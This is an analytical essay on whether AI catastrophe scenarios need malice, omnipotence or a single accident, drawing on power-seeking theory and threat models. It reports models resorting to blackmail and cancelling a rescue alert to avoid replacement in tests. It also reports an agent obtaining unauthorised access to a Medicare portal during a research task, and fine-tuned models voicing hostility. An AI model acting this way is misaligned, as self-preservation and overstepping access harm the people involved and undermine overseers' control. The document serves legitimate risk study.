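# AI catastrophe scenarios that need no malice, no omnipotence and no single accident

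## What are the three assumptions, and how can a scenario be tested against them?

An AI catastrophe scenario describes how artificial intelligence could do harm on the scale of a whole civilisation, up to killing everyone. In some published scenarios, a very capable system takes power by force. In others, a terrorist uses an AI model to make a pathogen, or people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they no longer decide anything important. Critics often answer all of these at once by objecting to three assumptions they think the scenarios share: that the machine is malevolent, that it is all-powerful, and that one mistake ends everything.

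The clearest published source for all three assumptions is the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, along with *We’re told to fear robots*, a Popular Science essay adapted from it. Pinker argues against two stories. In the older one, which he likens to Frankenstein and the Golem, a machine turns on its makers. In its extreme form, the machine is a computer that is "malevolent, universally empowered, always on, and tamper-proof", which he advises against building. He thinks the story confuses intelligence with motivation, since a clever machine need not want to dominate anybody.

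The newer story has no villain and is modeled on the tales of the genie and King Midas. Somebody gives an AI a goal, and the AI pursues it so literally that it drowns a town while regulating the water behind a dam, or turns everyone into paper clips. Pinker calls such scenarios self-refuting. They require engineers who are gifted enough to design an "omniscient and omnipotent AI" but would still "give it control of the universe without testing how it works". They also require a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a plain instruction. He argues that real technology develops in increments, with tests before release and corrections afterwards. He also argues that real intelligence is a collection of gadgets for particular problems, limited by the slow process of learning about the world.

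Pinker does not list three assumptions, and he does not claim that every scenario contains all of them. His genie story leaves out malice and depends only on the AI having unlimited power and on people giving it control without testing it. So a defender who shows only that AI need not be hostile has answered about half of the essay. Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* repeats the argument in nearly the same words but puts more emphasis on human cooperation. It argues that a machine trying to improve itself would need processors, power and robots, and could not get them "unless its human victims worked to give it control" of much of the engineered world.

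In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport, and stood by his view that most "doomer" scenarios are preposterous, starting with the paper-clip machine. He also restated an argument from 2018 that the scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that one can extrapolate from animals through humans to an omniscient superintelligence.

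Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument requires only that each generation of GPT models is more intelligent than the last, in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the models will at some point pass human intelligence. He also pointed out that in 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would get past failures such as adding one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that sum, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. This is a good answer to Pinker's doubts about progress, and the 2018 description of AI systems as idiot savants no longer fits well. It is a weaker answer to his point about power, because a system can be cleverer than any human and still be very far from omnipotent.

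In November, Pinker (2026) returned with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which a superintelligent system finds people "too much of an impediment", releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in a satirical scorecard of the quarrel titled *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, says that Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points" and treats AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard, and that Alexander expects people to hand that power over. If this summary is fair, the disagreement is more about what people will do than about the machine.

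### What counts as an existential catastrophe

"Doom" can mean several outcomes, and an assumption required for one may be unnecessary for another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three, building on earlier definitions by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Irreversible collapse of civilisation means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose any real influence over the future. An existential catastrophe is any of these. The broader term "catastrophic risk" also covers disasters from which humanity could recover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway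 Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies it to harm on the order of several million deaths, or to severe disruption of the global order.

Anyone who argues that a scenario ends in extinction has to explain why every group of people would die, even though people live all over the planet and some depend little on modern infrastructure. Disempowerment doesn't require a disaster, but whoever argues for it has to explain why people could never take back their influence. Heavy dependence on machines doesn't establish that, because people often delegate decisions and keep the means to reverse them.

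Sienicki and Sienicki put the point in terms of probability. Let C be some AI-driven catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, let E be the event that at least one of the three endpoints comes about, and let Q be the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The product covers disasters from which humanity does not recover. The last term covers existential outcomes that arrive without such a disaster, including a slow slide into disempowerment. Arguments about human resilience mostly concern Q, so even if they are entirely right, they can leave the last term unchanged.

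Surveys tend to blur the distinction between extinction and disempowerment. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who fears only extinction and one who fears only disempowerment could give the same answer, so the result cannot support a claim about either outcome alone.

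### Threat models

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could lead to a catastrophe, together with the assumptions each step needs. Chin builds such accounts from a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that the AI creates bioweapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin prefers the name "risk pathway modeling" because "threat modeling" has its own meaning in cybersecurity and suggests an attacker, while some AI risks have no clear attacker. Many writers use the terms interchangeably, and in that looser sense a threat model doesn't need an attacker.

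A disaster scenario usually needs more than three steps. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a longer chain: a hazardous process has effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and then survival or recovery fails as well. They insist that each link needs its own argument, since evidence for one does not carry over to the rest. Pinker has made much the same demand from the opposite side. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes, with some sympathy, his complaint about people who lay out a chain of abstract reasoning while "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

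The threat models at issue fall into five families:

- In a takeover by misaligned AI, one or more systems whose aims differ from what their developers or users intend seize control against human opposition.
- In human misuse, a person, a group or a government deliberately uses AI to do mass harm, for instance by making a biological weapon.
- In a gradual loss of influence, people and institutions delegate more and more to AI until they have no realistic way to take it back.
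- In failures among many AIs, systems that each work acceptably interact to produce a harm that none of them would have caused alone.
- In war, the race to build AI, or its use by armed forces, pushes states into a conflict of catastrophic size.

### The removal test

Pinker's complaint suggests testing a threat model by removing one assumption and checking whether the remaining steps still lead to the stated outcome. If they do, the scenario doesn't depend on that assumption. If they need a weaker assumption in its place, or lead to a less severe outcome, the scenario has to be revised. If the steps no longer connect, the scenario fails.

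The test has to consider the same outcome before and after an assumption is removed. Otherwise, a scenario about extinction can seem to pass the test when, without the assumption, it leads only to disempowerment.

A critic who wrongly thinks a scenario depends on an assumption will underestimate how probable the scenario is. Suppose a scenario seems to require a machine that is both hostile and extremely powerful, and that each trait has a one in ten chance of arising, independently of the other. The chance of both is one in a hundred. If the scenario does not need hostility, the chance rises to one in ten. A scenario that passes this test may still be improbable, because its remaining steps may be unlikely for reasons unrelated to the assumption.

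Each of the three assumptions also bundles together claims that need separate removal.

Malice is the simplest of the three assumptions to analyze. It means wanting to harm people for its own sake, but an AI could also harm people as a side effect or as a means to something else. Writers on AI risk use the term "instrumental goals" for goals that a system pursues because they help with another goal, such as acquiring resources or continuing to operate. The system in the *AI 2027* ending kills people because they are in its way, and the quoted passage doesn't describe it as hating them. Whether real systems would acquire such goals depends, according to Sienicki and Sienicki, on the system and the constraints around it. Any malice a catastrophe requires could also come from a person, such as a terrorist, and the model that person uses need not have aims of its own.

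Power is hard to judge because it comes in degrees. Omnipotence would be the ability to achieve any aim at once, regardless of the limits of physics, knowledge, time or resistance. A decisive advantage can require far less power, because it only has to overcome the opposition actually present. An army with rifles has a decisive advantage over a village without them, but it is not omnipotent. A more modest power would be the ability to help a would-be poisoner through one difficult step. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that even a narrow capability can become consequential when it works through a powerful interface or feeds into a critical decision. The amount of power a scenario needs therefore depends on how well people defend themselves, so the assumption concerns their defences as well as the AI.

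"A single accident" is the most ambiguous of the three assumptions. It can mean one mistake (such as handing over control without tests), one decisive event (such as a takeover in a single week), or one system that does all the damage. Chin's historical parallels show that an event can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US stock indices fell and rebounded in under half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. A single large sell order helped to set off the crash, but high-frequency trading algorithms, which the market had come to depend on over years, made it worse. The crash was therefore one event, but more than one system caused it. The 1973 military coup in Chile, which Chin compares with a sudden AI takeover, was also one decisive event, but it was not an accident because the officers had coordinated it in secret.

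A decisive scenario is a catastrophe caused by one large, abrupt event. An accumulative scenario builds up from many smaller harms, which weaken society until it cannot recover. Pinker's 2018 objection concerns the mistake of handing control to an AI without testing it, and does not specify how long the harm takes or how many systems contribute to it.

### Six risks in one table

Chin's classification rates six catastrophic risks on several of these points separately, which makes it convenient for trying the method. "Intent" distinguishes misuse from accident. "Competency" distinguishes harm from an AI succeeding at something people do not want from harm from an AI failing at something they do want. A "linear" path runs from cause to effect in a traceable line, while a "non-linear" path involves feedback, cascades or small failures that combine in unforeseen ways. "Variable" means the dimension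 is not specifically relevant to the risk.

| Risk | Intent | Competency | Who acts | Number of agents | Causal path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single | Linear |
| Cyber offence | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single | Linear |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single | Linear |
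| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multiple | Non-linear |
| Environmental risks | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear |
| Geopolitical risks | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear |

Four of the five families have a counterpart here. Weapons and cyber offence are forms of misuse, the two kinds of loss of control correspond to takeover and to gradual loss of influence, and the geopolitical row covers the route to war. The fifth family, failures among many AIs, has no row and appears only as a feature of gradual loss of control. The environmental row, which covers carbon emissions from data centres, belongs to none of the five families.

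The scenarios in the first three rows of the table rely on the assumption that a single system acts through a single chain of events. Removing it would mean rebuilding them with several agents or a more tangled path. Gradual loss of control does not rely on this assumption. The geopolitical scenario is harder to classify, because Chin rates its path as non-linear but adds that almost any event could set off the conflict. A war might therefore have one obvious trigger but be as large as it is because of years of rivalry.

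Power is harder to judge because none of the columns measures it. An AI that is competent in Chin's sense may be competent at only one narrow task. The hazards in the six pathways are a better guide to how much power each one assumes. Sudden loss of control starts from superintelligence, gradual loss of control from AI with general capabilities, and the environmental pathway from data centres that use a lot of energy, regardless of the models' capabilities.

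The consequences differ just as widely. Only the sudden pathway ends in human extinction. The gradual one ends with people losing their autonomy, and the others end in mass casualties, damaged infrastructure, environmental harm or war. By Chin's definitions those are catastrophes, but each would need further steps to become existential.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective, that the six risks are not exhaustive, that each pathway illustrates one scenario among many, and that the work assigns no probabilities or severities. The paper also rates competency inconsistently for gradual loss of control, marking it "competent" in the summary table above but "variable" in the detailed discussion. The pathway for sudden loss of control, the scenario on which Pinker focuses his criticism, comes from a work of fiction. Chin remarks that arguments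 for this risk typically do not spell out the physical steps that would lead to the catastrophe, which is a real weakness.

The "variable" rating under intent for sudden loss of control bears most directly on malice. Chin explains that the AI does not have to intend the catastrophe and only has to be competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in one. On that rating, the takeover scenario does not require hostility. But the intent column sorts risks into misuse and accident, and an AI that kills people because they obstruct its plans fits neither well, since it would be acting on purpose but without malevolence.

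## Does an AI have to hate people to destroy them?

The system in the *AI 2027* ending kills people because they are in its way. Long before people had chatbots, computer scientists and philosophers worked out why a machine might do this without hating anyone. Their account, the argument from indifference, has two steps. An AI can be very capable without caring about people, and an AI that doesn't care about people will often have a reason to take things from them, almost regardless of its goal.

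### The argument from indifference

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A system could excel at all three and devote itself to counting grains of sand.

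Pinker should accept the orthogonality thesis, since his complaint that doomers confuse intelligence with motivation is very nearly the same idea. But the thesis also means that intelligence doesn't make a machine kind any more than it makes it power-hungry, so a very intelligent machine could give human beings no thought at all. The remaining dispute is whether a machine with no desire to dominate would still have reasons to seek control.

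The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein point out in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the classic arguments generally use a stronger version of the thesis. It treats an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. The weak version doesn't support this, because it concerns only which minds are possible, and developers don't choose minds at random. Pinker can therefore reject the strong version while accepting the weak one.

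Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals call for the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources regardless of anyone's safety, because all of this would help it win more games. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, a qualification that people who quote him often drop.

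Bostrom argued more generally that some things are worth pursuing for a wide range of final goals and situations, because "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". His examples include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources.

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

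1. An AI pursues some goal over a long period, and the goal is not to harm people.
2. More resources would improve its chances of success, and so would staying switched on.
3. People hold many of those resources, and people can switch it off.
4. The AI gives little or no weight to what happens to people.
5. It has the ability to take the resources or to prevent interference, and it does so.

Step 4 requires only indifference to people, not hatred. A company that paves a meadow for a car park can destroy the voles' home without hating them. The comparison makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is because, unlike an AI's developers, the voles did not design the company, test it for years or keep the power to close it down. Steps 4 and 5 therefore need separate arguments, and most of the serious criticism concerns them.

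Giving the AI a modest goal may not make it safe. Salib and Goldstein retell a version of Bostrom's paper-clip story in which the AI has to make exactly one million clips. It makes them and then checks its count. Because it can never be quite certain that the count is right, it keeps checking, and eventually converts the solar system into equipment for counting paper clips. The AI does this without malfunctioning. It values only one thing, so it will accept any harm to others for even a tiny gain in certainty.

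### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical form to part of the argument that Omohundro and Bostrom had made in prose.

Suppose an agent must choose between shutting down, which leads permanently to outcome A, and staying on, which lets it pick outcome B or C later. The agent is patient, so it cares only about where it ends up. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six possible orders, and we consider each of them.

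| Reward for A (after shutdown) | Reward for B | Reward for C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Run on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Run on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Run on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Run on |

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it reach either of two others. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes, and in four of them the agent has to keep running to get its favourite. None of the six rankings rewards survival as such. Running is more often the better choice because it leads to more of the outcomes. If it led to 99 outcomes instead of two, and every ranking counted equally, it would be the better choice 99 times in 100.

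The general proof uses a swap that can be seen in the table. Exchanging the rewards of A and B in any row where shutting down is best produces a row where running on is best. Every row of the first kind therefore has a partner of the second kind, so shutting down can never be best in a majority of rows.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it might want from there:

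Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the present state, V*(s) is the total reward the best plan would collect from that state onwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, the shutdown state has a power of 2, the average reward for A. The running state has a power of about 2.67, the average reward for the better of B and C.

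The theorem covers any finite set of states. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the agent has at least as much power in the first state for "most" reward functions. If the agent also has no other route into either set of futures, moving toward the larger set tends to be optimal. Here, "most" means that among all the ways of shuffling the rewards over the states, at least as many favour the larger set as the smaller.

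This is a real result, but it does not by itself predict how an actual AI model would behave. It describes optimal policies, meaning the best possible plan for a given reward function, whereas training produces a system that has learned some pattern of behaviour and may not maximise anything. It also counts reward functions without considering which of them training would produce. Staying switched on is also far less than taking over, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would go on to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

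The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, leaves aside whether AI systems maximise anything, but he presses the points about training and about the gap between avoiding shutdown and taking over. He shows how little the counting proves by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and in which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Agents might really go in, which would give developers an easy fix. Or a clever agent might notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and ignore their number, but in that case the number of states was weak evidence about shutdown too.

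The dilemma is a strong objection to the counting argument, but a weaker one to Omohundro's original idea, which doesn't depend on counting. His robot cannot win at chess while it is switched off or busy with another task.

Thorstad also questions whether an agent could easily have ended up with shuffled values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With blackmail and murder added to the list, most shufflings of his values would make him favour a crime. He is still not lucky to be law-abiding, because his upbringing did not shuffle his values. A trained AI is in a similar position if its training is reasonably good.

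In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assume that a trained agent has learned one of the many goals that fit the rewards it received. They prove that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when a new situation gives it the choice. This closes part of the gap, but it still treats the goals compatible with training as about equally likely, which Thorstad denies for systems trained on most of what people have written about right and wrong.

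### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into premises and estimated the probability that each would hold by 2070, assuming the earlier ones did. He circulated his paper, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in 2021 and published it in 2022. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy.

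| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Where malice could enter |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Nowhere |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Nowhere |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | As one form of misalignment among many |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | As one possible motive |
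| The problem grows until humanity has lost all its power | 40% | As a reason for the systems to persist |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Nowhere |

The figures multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Since the estimate doubled in about a year, the figures seem best read as a record of which links in the argument he thought weak.

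None of the premises requires malice, though it could make some of them more likely. A system that hated people would satisfy the fourth premise, but so would one that sought more computers to finish its work. Someone who proved that AI will never be malevolent would rule out one way of satisfying that premise, but would still have to show that the others are improbable. Carlsmith's 5% is an estimate of the chance of disempowerment, though people sometimes misquote it as the chance that everyone dies.

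The third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. If so, it is hard to find a useful goal that is safe, and systems with bad goals will tend to seek power. The total probability is quite sensitive to this idea. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's other numbers but gives the fourth premise a probability of 10% gets a total of less than 1%.

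### How much power, and at whose expense?

Thorstad's main objection is that the usual defences of instrumental convergence establish something much weaker than the chain requires. He separates three claims:

- *Goal realization*: some things, such as money or power, would improve the chances of success for agents with many different goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
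- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

Hardly anyone would deny goal realization, the claim that things like money and power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. In his definition, Bostrom writes that this implies goal pursuit, the claim that many agents are likely to seek those things. Many later writers state only the first claim and assume that the second follows. Thorstad answers that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue money to some degree, but few rob banks and hardly any try to rule the world.

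An inequality makes it easier to see what is in dispute. Suppose that an agent weighs its options consistently. It will do something harmful for the sake of its goal when

p × V > w × H + K

where p is the improvement in its chance of reaching the goal, V is the value it places on the goal, H is the harm to people, w is the weight it gives to that harm, and K is the cost it expects from resistance, detection or failure. Hatred means that w is below zero, so that harm is attractive even when it achieves nothing else. Indifference means that w is zero. Thorstad's bank example concerns an agent whose w is comfortably above zero, and for such an agent the usefulness of money settles very little.

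Misalignment alone is not enough to make an AI dangerous either. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would worry about it. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the system gives far too little weight (w) to some forms of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it values some achievable goal so highly that V outweighs even a very large harm. The argument works only if there is reason to expect one of these, and Thorstad thinks the usual reasons fall short.

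An AI could do harm without hating anyone, and one common reason is that developers often reward the wrong thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. In a real but smaller example, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head. Another common reason is that a goal that works well in training can turn into a different one in a new environment. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

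Thorstad replies that these are simple systems. A language model does not receive its goals as a single bare instruction, and it has a great deal of information about what people want. He gave Russell's cancer task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That test shows that the model knew what was wrong with the plan, which does make Russell's example look dated. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would act on that knowledge during a long task, when it meets an obstacle and nobody is asking about ethics. A model can know what people value without giving it weight, as anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should agree.

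Defenders can also reply that Carlsmith's fourth premise is about *some* misaligned systems, while Thorstad's catastrophic goal pursuit is about a wide range of intelligent agents. If companies run an enormous number of agents, a few bad ones might satisfy the premise. But the fifth premise would then be harder to defend, because those few would have to overcome people and presumably all the well-behaved agents.

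The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has criticised instrumental convergence on different grounds. Thorstad reports that Gallow's formal work also finds that superintelligent agents may lean toward keeping their options open. Gallow adds that disempowering humanity might close options off, for instance by leaving fewer agents to deal with. According to AI Frontiers, he sees "grains of truth" in the thesis but thinks the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome is greatly overstated. That seems a fair verdict on the theory. Goals alone do not lead to a takeover, so anyone who predicts one also has to say something about how the system acquired its values and how strongly it holds them.

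### Systems that learn from people

Salib and Goldstein think the classic argument describes the wrong sort of machine. The early writers imagined something like a chess engine, which searches for whatever action scores highest. Large language models first learn by imitating human text, and they pick up roughly human goals and manners as well as reasoning. On the classic view, much better reasoning should have come with a stronger tendency to maximise. Salib and Goldstein see no such tendency in language models, and they find it hard to imagine one using up the world to keep counting the same heap of paper clips.

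They do not expect this to last automatically. Reasoning models go through a second phase of training that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and other board games with moves that human experts found strange. The more of a model's behaviour comes from this phase, the less reassuring it is that the model began as an imitator.

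Even an AI that perfectly imitated people could be dangerous, because people are dangerous to one another. Salib and Goldstein expect humans and AI systems to compete for scarce resources, with incentives both to cooperate and to dominate by force. Which they choose will depend partly on what each side expects the other to do. Two armies on a border can end up at war because each fears that the other will strike first, even if the soldiers on both sides are decent people. An AI with human-like values could attack for the same reason, even if it were neither malicious nor a maximiser. Salib and Goldstein therefore want legal institutions as well as technical work, beginning with rights for sufficiently capable AIs to make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits.

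### Models that faced replacement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how 16 models from several developers behave when their goals or their continued operation are under threat. Aengus Lynch and colleagues published the results in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. Each model had an ordinary business goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive intends to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair.

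Many of the models tried blackmail, including Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Blackmail almost disappeared when the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's plans. A conflict of goals alone sometimes led models to leak confidential documents. In a more extreme scenario, which the researchers acknowledged was very contrived, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and most of the models would cancel the emergency alert needed to save him.

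The controls matter most for the question of malice, because a model with a grudge against executives should have misbehaved whether or not it was under threat. Instead, the models did harm when it served a purpose, and some called blackmail unethical in their written reasoning and then did it anyway. This weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding, because these models understood what they were doing.

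The experiments are poor evidence of how often this would happen in real use. The researchers had removed the gentler options and placed the compromising fact where the model could hardly miss it, a problem Lynch and colleagues raised themselves. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs when it wrote that it believed the situation was real, and in under 7% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. This counts against the theory that models were merely playing along with an obvious fiction, although what a model writes about its beliefs is uncertain evidence of them. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this whole line of research, comparing it to the attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes.

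Training can also change the result. Anthropic reported later in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never behaved this way in such scenarios, though the model also remarked more often than earlier ones that it seemed to be under test. A tendency that a developer can largely remove within a few months is not inevitable in intelligent systems, but it fits fairly well with Omohundro's definition of a drive as something that is present unless somebody counteracts it.

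### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 something similar happened outside the laboratory, on a much smaller scale, when an OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare portal and obtained both public and non-public data.

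OpenAI found the incident only later, while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and emailed the agency responsible on 10 September. According to the email, the model had found a way to make the server run instructions through the public reporting interface without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said much the same when he announced the breach. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and confirmed that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

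Not everybody accepted that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived code from the site sent every visitor to a guest entrance that needed no login, so the agent might have gone where the website directed it. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was still unclear whether this was a "hack" in the normal sense. OpenAI's email counts against the most innocent reading, because making a server carry out instructions goes beyond opening a page that needs no login. But both accounts could be partly true, and when Martin wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the logs that would settle the matter.

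Martin also describes an analysis in which the research lab Transluce found agents using recognised attack techniques against other public data sites in May and June. Transluce linked the activity to OpenAI and noted that the agents were doing "mundane data retrieval tasks which were not cyber-related". OpenAI responded that much of the activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating.

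The known facts suggest that the agent described as "rogue" in CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) was carrying out an assigned task rather than rebelling. It met an obstacle and treated unauthorised access as a way round it. That is instrumental behaviour in Bostrom's sense, in the service of a task that nobody would think dangerous. In Thorstad's terms, it is evidence for goal pursuit but falls far short of catastrophic goal pursuit, since the agent took files but there is no sign that it tried to gain lasting power or avoid shutdown. The incident came to light in a search through billions of runs, so it is no guide to how often agents do this, though it shows that even rare conduct will turn up somewhere in that many runs. Carlsmith's "some" describes this situation.

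Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He considers the breach an ordinary security failure and thinks fear of a "machine god" has made matters worse, because people who expect an AI that no barrier can hold rely entirely on giving it the right goals and neglect the barriers. His complaint has some merit, since good security raises K in the inequality, and a high enough K can stop an agent with poor values. But better security helps whether or not the agent meant harm, and the breach gives no reason to worry less about the agent's goals. Safer goals and better security both make the same act less likely.

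### What takes the place of malice

The takeover scenario can replace malevolence with a weaker assumption, that the system gives people's control over their future less weight than what it would gain by overriding them. The system must also be in a position where overriding people is useful and nobody stops it. Training might produce outright hostility as well, but the scenario doesn't require it.

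This assumption is easier to satisfy than malice, because it covers indifference, badly lopsided priorities and fear of what people might do. It is still a substantial claim, and the dispute is over how substantial. Models have already overridden people in small cases involving a replacement notice and a set of spending figures. Nobody has observed a model doing so where it would take away everyone's freedom, and Thorstad is right that the usefulness of overriding people is not enough to infer the large case from the small ones. Sienicki and Sienicki consider "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question for much the same reason, and would rather ask what objectives a system is pursuing, what actions it can take, how reliable the tests are, and whether people can still intervene.

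Permanent disempowerment and extinction also depend on different assumptions about what the AI values. For permanent disempowerment, it is enough that the AI gives too little weight to human control. It could value human lives highly, think poorly of human decisions, and keep everyone safe and comfortable with no say in anything. For extinction, it must also give too little weight to human survival, whether it kills people deliberately or ruins the conditions they live in while doing something else. A model that has absorbed ordinary human morality seems more likely to underrate people's authority than their lives, so removing malice weakens the case for extinction more than the case for disempowerment.

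Institutions can make Pinker's mistake in reverse by preparing only for enemies. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, concludes that the government's procedures were "well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity" but not for an incident like the Medicare one. OpenAI's warning went to an inbox for tips from the public and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

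## Where could malice still come from?

A takeover does not need a malicious AI, but a model might still acquire something like malice in training without anyone intending it, or a person might supply the malice. Pinker's objection to malevolent machines does not apply to scenarios with human villains, which have to be assessed separately.

### Hostile answers from insecure code

The best-known evidence that training can produce something like malice comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they briefly trained the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for help with Python programming with a reply containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. None of the examples involved violence or politics.

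The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. In some answers, it praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice, or expressed a wish to kill people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

The rates depend heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the often-quoted 20% comes from eight questions that the original team chose because the answers were interesting. The 6% rate on 48 questions fixed in advance is a better guide.

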